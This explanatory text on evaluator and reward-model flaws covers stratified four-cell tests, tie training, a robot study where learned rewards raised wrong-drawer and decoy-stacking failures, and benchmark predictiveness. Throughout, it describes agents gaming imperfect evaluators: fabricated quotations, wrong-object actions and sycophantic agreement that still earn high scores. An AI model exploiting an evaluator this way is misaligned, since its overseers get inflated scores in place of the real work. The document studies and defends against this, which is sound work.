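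On the starting agent's answers, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88, which most developers would consider good. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ ideally multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

| $\lambda$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Average acceptability |
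|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimisation first replaces B with A, a real improvement, and then replaces A with C, whose score is only 0.02 higher. Acceptability rises and then falls while the score keeps rising, as in the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues. The correlation is high because C is rare. A test set made up mostly of answers like C would have exposed the fault.

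### The four-cell test

To build such a test set, the developer first writes the intended quality as a rule that annotators can apply, for example: "An answer is supported if the document states every factual claim in it, or if the claim follows from the document without outside knowledge." Two annotators then label the same few hundred answers separately. Raw agreement can mislead if most answers get the same label, so it is better to correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

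$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but in the same proportions. With 90% agreement, $\kappa$ is 0.8 if half the answers are supported, but only 0.44 if 90% of them are. The developer reads the cases where the annotators disagree and revises the rule until they agree on most of them.

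Next, the developer lists rival features, meaning anything else that could have produced the same labels. The obvious ones are length, formatting, vocabulary, confident tone and the identity of the writer or model that produced the answer. The developer can quickly rank them by how well each one alone predicts the training labels. If quotation marks alone predict 95% of the labels, they are a serious rival. As in the feeding robot example, a rival can also be a distorted version of the quality itself, such as support for the first claim instead of every claim.

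For each look-alike, the developer collects cases that have both it and the intended quality, only one of them, or neither, and reports the evaluator's accuracy separately for each of the four combinations. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of test a stratified evaluation. The table compares two hypothetical evaluators on held-out data in which 95% of supported answers and 5% of unsupported ones contain quotations.

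| Cell | Share of held-out answers | Accuracy of a quotation detector | Accuracy of a support checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, with quotations | 47.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Supported, without quotations | 2.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Unsupported, with quotations | 2.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Unsupported, without quotations | 47.5% | 100% | 95% |
| All held-out answers | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The unsupported answers with quotations are the hard negatives. (For a robot, a hard negative might be a smooth, complete movement that handles the wrong object.) In a random sample of 1,000 held-out answers, only about 25 would fall into this cell. If the evaluator gets 20 of those right, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. With 160 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Random sampling produces too few of these cases, so the developer has to search for or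 write cases for the rare cells.

People can write these cases from scratch or edit existing answers, though an edit may change more than the intended feature. The cases in a cell should come from several sources. If one writer produces all the hard negatives, that writer's style becomes another look-alike, and the evaluator can pass by recognising it.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", but optimisation uses the score itself. The developer should therefore also compare scores between cells using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if an evaluator adds 2 points for support, 1.5 points for quotations and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC is 0.99 for supported answers with quotations against unsupported answers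 without them. The AUROC is 0.92 if both groups have quotations or neither does, and only 0.64 for supported answers without quotations against unsupported answers with them (the hard negatives).

This evaluator has learned to detect support and does better than chance even in the hardest comparison. But an agent can gain 1.5 points just by adding a quotation. Before optimising, the developer needs to know both whether the evaluator usually ranks the cells correctly and how many points the look-alike adds.

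Look-alikes that vary in degree, such as length or speed, also need cases at extreme values, since the reaching robot exploited a feature with only a small weight. Testing every combination of look-alikes soon becomes impractical, because five of them and the quality itself make 64 combinations. It is more realistic to test each look-alike separately and add combinations only for features that agents could easily produce together.

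### Finding rivals that nobody listed

The four-cell test covers only the features on the developer's list. Training the evaluator several times with different random seeds may reveal others, because the copies may rely on different features and disagree on unusual answers. But if one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, all the copies may rely on it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they learned the intended quality.

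Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deal with this by training the copies to differ. Their example is a set of photographs that show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. One network has several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Every head must label the training photographs correctly, but on a separate pool of unlabelled photographs the heads' predictions must be as close to statistically independent as possible. The training minimises the mutual information between the predictions $a$ and $b$ of each pair of heads:

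$$\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between two heads' predictions is zero if knowing one prediction reveals nothing about the other. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because one head could use the same feature as another and output the opposite answer throughout the pool. If two independent heads each predict "cow" for half the pool, they disagree on about half of it. One head may then classify by animal and the other by background, and labelling one picture of a cow in a desert shows which head is right.

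Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, after removing every training example of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, the method reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of two ordinary models gave 36.0%, because ordinary training had not produced a good model to pick. With four labels, the method did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

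A developer who already knows the look-alike may do better by using that knowledge. On photographs of faces, the method reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group, while another method, tuned using labels for the misleading feature, reached 81.1%.

Lee and colleagues use the labels to choose a head, but a developer can also use the disagreements between heads to decide what to test. In the document example, the developer would train several heads on the labelled answers and run them on a varied pool of unlabelled ones. Annotators would then label the answers on which the heads differ most, and the developer would read those answers to see what each head responds to. If one head accepts every answer that repeats the wording of the question, the developer adds repeated wording to the list and gives it its own four cells.

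This method can find only differences that show up in the pool. If quotations and support always go together there as well, a head that follows quotations and one that follows support make the same predictions, and training cannot separate them. The heads may also differ over something trivial, so the developer still has to judge whether agents could exploit the difference.

### Breaking the link in the training data

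When a test shows that the evaluator relies on a look-alike, collecting more examples from the same source doesn't help much. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) traces the reliance to two properties of the data that don't disappear as the dataset grows. Preferred answers may have more of the look-alike on average. Even if the averages are equal, the difference in the look-alike between two answers may vary with the difference in their real quality, and so help to predict which one is preferred.

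Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the look-alike. A random draw decides which answer in each pair counts as preferred. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the expected training loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}+\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\right]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore reduces the weight of any feature that differs between them.

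Some ties help more than others, because a model learns nothing from a tie whose two answers it already scores equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model without ties, then chose the ties whose two answers it scored most differently. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate evaluator. The scores in the Bradley–Terry formula come from the model's own probabilities, so a look-alike in the data can mislead the model much as it can mislead a separate evaluator.

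In one task, a small language model had to recommend one of two hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term for each hotel. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, tended to favour the right hotel in training but the wrong one in the test data. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model was right 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones, so many errors remained even though the look-alike was known and easy to remove.

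Both tasks were artificial, and the experimenters knew exactly which features were irrelevant. In realistic tasks, it is harder to make pairs of answers that are equally good. If deleting a quotation also deletes the evidence for a claim, the two answers are no longer equally good, and labelling them as a tie trains the evaluator to ignore part of the intended quality.

Sometimes suitable pairs are already in the data. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained a language model to prefer reference answers to its own. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's own answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary training on all the pairs would mostly teach style. Yamamoto and Kawahara had another language model identify the style-only pairs, reversed the preference in those, and multiplied their weight by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the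 share of pairs with a factual difference.

If two pairs in five differ in fact, each of the three style-only pairs is reversed and given a weight of 2/3. The two factual pairs push the model towards the reference style by 2 units, and the reversed pairs push it back by 3 × 2/3 = 2. Dropping the style-only pairs would leave the push from the factual ones. On a reading-comprehension test, this method improved accuracy, while ordinary DPO with the same reference answers did not. The pushes cancel exactly only on average, at the start of training, and if the difference in style is the same in every pair. If the model that sorts the pairs mistakes fluent errors for correct answers, reversing those pairs trains the model to prefer the errors.

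Other methods change the evaluator instead of the data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier remedies require someone to name the look-alikes in advance. Their evaluator splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts. It predicts the score from only one part, and training removes from the other part any information that could predict people's preferences. They report that this evaluator is less sensitive to length and flattery. But training uses the preference labels to determine what belongs in the scoring part, so a look-alike that predicts the labels as well as the real quality does could also end up there.

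### What the labels cannot separate

Annotators can be misled by the same look-alike as the evaluator. If they all trust quotations without checking them against the document, they will label the hard negatives as supported, and the evaluator will appear to pass. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that differences between annotators can help identify the real quality if every annotator responds to all of it and no irrelevant feature influences them all. They note that an irrelevant feature that influences every annotator can't be distinguished from part of the real quality.

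More careful labelling can remove some shared errors. For the four-cell test, the developer can give annotators more time than they had for the training data, or ask them to find the passage that supports each claim. A reply to the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* makes a similar point about ties. Training on pairs that look equally good after careful checking can reduce the weight of features that fool only hurried judges, but it cannot correct mistakes that careful judges also make.

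Annotators will disagree on some cases however clearly the developer writes the rule. One may accept an inference that seems obvious, while another insists that the document state it. Accuracy on these cases mostly shows which annotator the evaluator resembles, so the developer should report it separately instead of settling the labels by majority vote. Narrowing the rule until everyone agrees may leave out part of what the company wants. If the rule accepted only claims that the document states word for word, annotators would agree almost perfectly, but accurate paraphrases would count as unsupported.

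## Testing the evaluator on the agents' own behaviour before optimisation

Written test cases can show that an evaluator overrates unsupported answers that include quotations, but not whether optimisation will make such answers more common, because that also depends on what else the agents do and how the evaluator scores it. The developer can find out by running the starting agents, labelling what they do and comparing the scores the evaluator gives to different kinds of success and failure. Luo and colleagues worked out this check while studying the robot that opened the wrong drawer more often even as its success rate rose.

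### The wrong drawer

A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The simulator recorded the drawers' positions, which the evaluator never received, so they served as an independent measure.

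The evaluator, Robometer, takes eight video frames and a written instruction, and outputs the probability that the robot has carried it out. Luo and colleagues froze Robometer and trained the robot's policy against it by reinforcement learning, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. As a control, they repeated the training with the middle drawer's actual opening as the reward. They also tried a second evaluator, RoboReward-8B. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

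| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each change has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. The control shows that the evaluator caused the problem, since both used the same task, starting policy and training algorithm. Three more runs each with Robometer and the true reward gave similar results. The smallest increase in wrong-drawer failures in the eight Robometer runs was 7.4 points, and the largest in the eight control runs was 4.1. The difference between the two rewards also persisted when Luo and colleagues varied the 20 mm threshold between 5 and 40 mm.

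They repeated the experiment from a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned evaluators, and compared each test attempt before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than opening the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training had mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, whether right or wrong.

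The policies then controlled a physical arm in front of a real cabinet, without further training. Over 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2% and the control policies 10.0%. The gap between the Robometer and control policies was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The effect therefore carried over to hardware, but its size there is uncertain. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward.

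### Why the evaluator looked accurate

Developers commonly check that the evaluator separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. The success rate did rise, but it counts all failures the same, so it doesn't change when a robot that used to stop short of the handle starts pulling the wrong drawer.

Robometer, the evaluator, also had a high AUROC on the starting policy's attempts. It reached 0.850, meaning that the success outscored the failure in 85% of success-failure pairs, with ties counting as half. The 512 attempts consisted of 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, so only about 17% of the pairs compared a success with a wrong-drawer failure.

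| Failures paired with the 88 successes | Number of pairs | Share in which the success scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 72 wrong-drawer failures | 6,336 | 53.9% |
| 352 other failures | 30,976 | 91.4% |
| All 424 failures | 37,312 | 85.0% |

Because every pair belongs to exactly one kind of failure, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=w\,A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{other}},\qquad w=\frac{\text{wrong-drawer failures}}{\text{all failures}}$$

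Here $w$ is 72/424, or about 0.17, so the overall AUROC is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures, but those were only about a sixth of the failures. Even if it had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. On attempts from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.372, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. The four-cell test avoids this masking by reporting each cell separately.

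Luo and colleagues also rescored the stored videos with different instructions. With an instruction to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. With an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that had opened the middle drawer higher (0.75 on average) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). It had learned to recognise a robot opening a drawer, but its scores depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

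### Which behaviours become more common

An AUROC compares failures only with successes. Optimisation can replace any behaviour with any other, so how common a failure becomes also depends on the many attempts that score badly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a simple rule for how that frequency changes.

Let $r(y)$ be the score of behaviour $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ its probability under the starting agent, and $\pi(y)$ its probability after optimisation. Training maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't bring any gain, which requires

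$$r(y)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

to have the same value for every behaviour. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the rule behind the earlier example with answers A, B and C: optimisation multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and then rescales. The result is an exponential tilt of the starting probabilities.

Now group the behaviours into classes, such as successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures. If a class starts with share $p_0$, its new share is

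$$p=p_0\,\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda} \text{ within the class}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda} \text{ over all behaviour}}$$

Under weak optimisation $\lambda$ is large, so $e^{r/\lambda}$ is close to $1+r/\lambda$. Writing $m_c$ for the average score in the class and $m$ for the average over all behaviour gives

$$p\approx p_0\left(1+\frac{m_c-m}{\lambda}\right)$$

A class therefore becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false claims.

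Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Other failures therefore averaged about 0.18. With $\lambda=2$, the formula predicts that successes rise from 17.2% to about 20% and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to about 16%, while other failures become less common. Optimisation can increase wrong-drawer failures even if the evaluator scores successes higher, as long as it scores wrong-drawer failures above the clumsy attempts that make up most of the starting behaviour.

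As optimisation continues, the same comparison applies to the current agents instead of the starting ones. Low-scoring failures disappear and the overall average rises, so a class can grow at first and shrink later. If every drawer attempt scored exactly its class average, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to a peak of 37% and start to fall only once successes had reached 59%.

In practice, scores vary within each class, and strong optimisation favours the class with the most attempts among the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler set-up, where training only adjusted the choice among 24 fixed random inputs to an unchanging control policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is ordinary overoptimisation, like the falling gold score in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A developer watching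 the success rate would notice it, but could mistake the milder case for progress.

### What a behaviour competes with

On the drawer task, an attempt that opened the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt. On the second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so if training made it favour one position, stacks of one cube replaced only stacks of the other. The relevant comparison was therefore between the average scores of decoy stacks and correct stacks.

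Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. This pattern predicted more decoy stacks when the decoy stood in that position, and training raised them from 20% of attempts to 69%. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, the pattern predicted no increase, and training against the same evaluator eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88%.

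Language models raise the same issue. Optimisation can't swap a hard question for an easy one, so an answer competes only with other answers to the same question. If fabricated quotations appear mainly on hard questions, where most answers score badly, answers containing them may score below the overall average and still be the best-scoring answers to those questions. In the document example, the developer should therefore draw several answers to each question and, within each question, compare the average scores of answers with and without fabricated quotations.

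### The check and its record

The check has four steps:

1. Run the starting agent once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, an instance of the suspected failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the evaluator.
4. Compare the average score of the suspected failure with that of the attempts it competes with. If it is higher, expect optimisation to make the failure more common.

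In these experiments, the check used between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run used 5,040. A simulator can often label the attempts. If a person has to label them from video at 20 seconds each, labelling 512 takes about three hours and labelling 5,040 takes 28 hours.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies, each with several training runs that used the same evaluator and started from the same policy. They made seven of the nine predictions before training, and all nine were right. The "re-rendered" rows refer to a repaired evaluator described below.

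| Task | Evaluator | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | More (made after training) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | More | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | More | 14% → 25% |
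| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | More (made after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Robometer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | More | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
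| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | Robometer, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The rise from 14% to 16% in the fifth row matches the rise under the true reward, so it doesn't count against the prediction.

This is a strong record for a test that takes so little work, but the nine studies cover only two tasks and related control policies. The result also depends on choosing the right competitors. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so a developer who compared decoy stacks with that average would have wrongly expected them to increase. The same mistake would have produced a false alarm with two decoy colours. A developer has to understand how the agent chooses between behaviours before applying the rule to a new task.

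The check predicts the direction of a change but is a poor guide to its size. The gap in average scores was 0.36 for the second starting policy and only 0.07 for the published recipe, yet the recipe caused a far larger increase. Luo and colleagues could estimate sizes only after training, when they knew how much the evaluator score had risen. For Robometer on the drawer task, the tilt gave an estimated increase of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, compared with a measured increase of 10.2 points over eight runs. For another evaluator, it gave an estimated increase of 33 points in success, about twice the measured increase.

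The check also requires somebody to think of the type of failure and be able to label it. It would have found nothing if the labels had recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. A practical way to find types of failure to label is to read the starting agent's highest-scoring failures, because optimisation may favour them. Failures that the starting agent almost never produces are harder to catch, because a few hundred attempts may contain none.

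The tilt only reweights existing behaviour, but training all the parameters of a policy can also create new behaviour. So even if the check finds no problem, the developer still has to repeat it during the run on attempts from the current agents.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

When the check predicts a problem, the evaluator itself has to change, because optimising more gently only delays the problem. From the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

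Luo and colleagues removed any credit an attempt earned by moving objects that the instruction didn't name. After each simulated attempt, they reset those objects to their starting positions in every frame, re-rendered the frames and scored them with the same Robometer. An attempt that had pulled the upper drawer now looked like an arm moving in front of a stationary drawer. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, while the average for successes hardly changed.

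Training policies on the re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, much as training with the true reward did. On the stacking task, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

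To check whether re-rendering alone had helped, Luo and colleagues also trained policies on frames re-rendered without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures rose as before. They also tried a cruder rule that gave a score of zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly every successful attempt also nudged another drawer.

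The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can reset individual objects and an instruction that identifies the right object. Text is not so easily separated. In the document example, the developer would have to delete the quotations that support no claim, which requires the same judgement the evaluator was supposed to make.

If labels are available, a developer can train a small classifier to recognise success. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task. It scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.05, compared with an average of 0.12 for all attempts. Training agents on its scores raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures.

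### Do benchmarks predict the result of optimisation?

The four-step check tests one evaluator for one suspected failure. Before running it, a developer usually has to choose among several evaluators, often with the help of a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled answers. The direct alternative is to optimise an agent against each candidate and compare the results. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes such an experiment with nine evaluators. Each evaluator was used to select answers to 8,000 prompts, a language model was trained on those choices, and people compared the nine resulting models in 12,190 votes. Few developers have the resources to do this for every candidate, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of less resource-intensive tests designed to predict the outcome.

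An evaluator's accuracy on labelled pairs partly predicts how much quality improves when agents are optimised against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten evaluators on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each evaluator in turn as the true measure of quality for the other nine. The rank correlation between an evaluator's accuracy and the quality gained by optimising against it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Evaluators with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different gains.

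One result from Wen and colleagues seems to count against testing on the agents' own behaviour. When they replaced the benchmark's answers with answers from the model they were going to optimise, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. However, they created their evaluators' faults by flipping labels at random, which probably adds scattered errors rather than a consistent preference for one kind of failure. They also measured overall accuracy, which averages over kinds of failure, like the overall AUROC on the drawer task. The agents' own attempts are most useful when the developer sorts them by type.

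The quality of the compared answers mattered more. The most informative test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and good answers with middling ones for reinforcement learning, presumably because reinforcement learning moved the model far enough to make good answers common. The subject of the prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts.

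In *RewardBench 2*, a larger comparison, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between the two kinds of optimisation. They built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the evaluator to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 evaluators, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on other tasks. They then used 17 evaluators for reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced almost equally good models.

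Some evaluators near the top of the benchmark did badly when used to train an agent because they had a different base model from the agent. Malik and colleagues therefore suggest applying the highest scorer's training recipe to a model from the agent's family, rather than simply downloading the highest scorer.

The design of the test cases can determine whether a benchmark predicts anything. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the true quality of selected answers departed from the evaluator's score as best-of-n went up to 1,024 candidates. It covered 14 public evaluators for mathematics and used more than 500,000 scored answers for each. The paper then tested 16 designs that needed less computation and reported $r^2$, the share of the differences in overoptimisation that each design accounted for.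 The table gives five of these designs, for two language models.

| Correct solutions in each test case | Wrong solutions in each test case | $r^2$, mathematics model | $r^2$, general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
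| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The mathematics questions in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, use the design in the top row, and scores on them predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so an evaluator could identify the correct solution by its length. Adding wrong solutions helped when they came from different models, which make different mistakes, but not when they repeated the same mistake in another style.

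The benchmark designs that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting reinforcement learning results. One design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for overoptimisation reached 0.74 for reinforcement learning, where another design exceeded 0.83. With only 14 evaluators, that difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation is useful for checking a benchmark but is a poor target when designing one.

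Later benchmarks vary in how well they predict the results of optimising against an evaluator. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, and the two older benchmarks in its comparison did worse. Tests have predicted results better when they matched the task more closely or examined more than the verdict. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a general multilingual benchmark had an $r^2$ below 0.1 with the results of training against 17 evaluators, while a benchmark of cultural knowledge exceeded 0.6. *R-Align* (2026) studied language-model judges that give reasons for their verdicts. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted training results poorly, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on one dataset. Each benchmark's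 creators ran the comparison themselves, which may have favoured their own design.

These correlations all concern average quality after optimisation. On the drawer task, both learned evaluators raised the success rate, so even a benchmark that predicted success perfectly would not have revealed the problem with the upper drawer. A developer can use a benchmark with prompts from the intended task to discard weak evaluators, but still has to run the four-step check on the rest.

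## Finding out which features the evaluator uses

A developer can use the four-step check to predict that fabricated quotations will become more common, but not to explain why they score highly. The evaluator may respond to the quotation marks, or to the length or confident tone of the answers that contain them. Once the developer knows which feature raises the score, they can look for other exploits that use it. The most direct way to find out is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes.

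### Editing one feature at a time

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without quotations is not enough. If careful writers quote more, their answers are probably better in other ways too, and the averages would differ even if the evaluator ignored quotations. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead measure the average effect of a feature on the score:

$$E[r(y_1)-r(y_0)]$$

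Here $r$ is the evaluator score, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two versions of the same answer that differ only in that $y_1$ has the feature.

A short program can delete quotation marks, but changing the tone of an answer usually takes a language model, which tends to change other things as well. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this problem by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring how beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typing errors caused the difference.

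The control is a second rewrite that restores the feature. After it, the review began with a vowel again but kept its corrected spelling, and it still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate, zero. Over many reviews, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero as the share of misspelt words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

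The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Suppose a rewriter adds a sentence when it makes an answer more confident and deletes one when it makes an answer less confident. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as confidence, and the estimate mixes the effects of both. Comparing the lengths of the rewrites would reveal this particular problem.

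For several high-ranking reward models, Reber and colleagues found that comparing averages gave much larger estimates of length's effect than double rewriting did. One of these models was designed to remove another's length bias, and double rewriting showed less improvement than the averages suggested.

Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also affect the score differently from removing it from answers that have it. Before optimisation, the effect of adding it usually matters more, because agents can gain by adding whatever raises the score.

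The developer needs more than a feature's average effect on the score to predict how optimisation will change its frequency. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the exponential tilt gives a rough estimate. If a feature adds $\delta$ to the score of any answer and is otherwise unrelated to the score, optimisation multiplies the odds that it appears by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.1$, a feature found in 1% of the starting agent's answers would rise to about 3% if $\delta$ were 0.1 and about 60% if $\delta$ were 0.5.

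### Biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used edits to test five public reward models. Four were near the top of RewardBench 2, and the fifth, based on a model called DeBERTa, was older and weaker. They ran four kinds of edit:

- **Length.** Each school mathematics problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). The test measured how often the reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.
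- **Hedging.** The correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
- **Agreement.** The user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The test counted how often the reward model then preferred the user's answer.
- **Order.** The correct choice moved between positions A and D in multiple-choice mathematics questions. The test measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions.

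| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, wordy correct answer | Loss of accuracy from hedging (points) | Agreement with a wrong user | Spread across positions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 27.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 17.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 7.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 10.8 |
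| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 7.6 |

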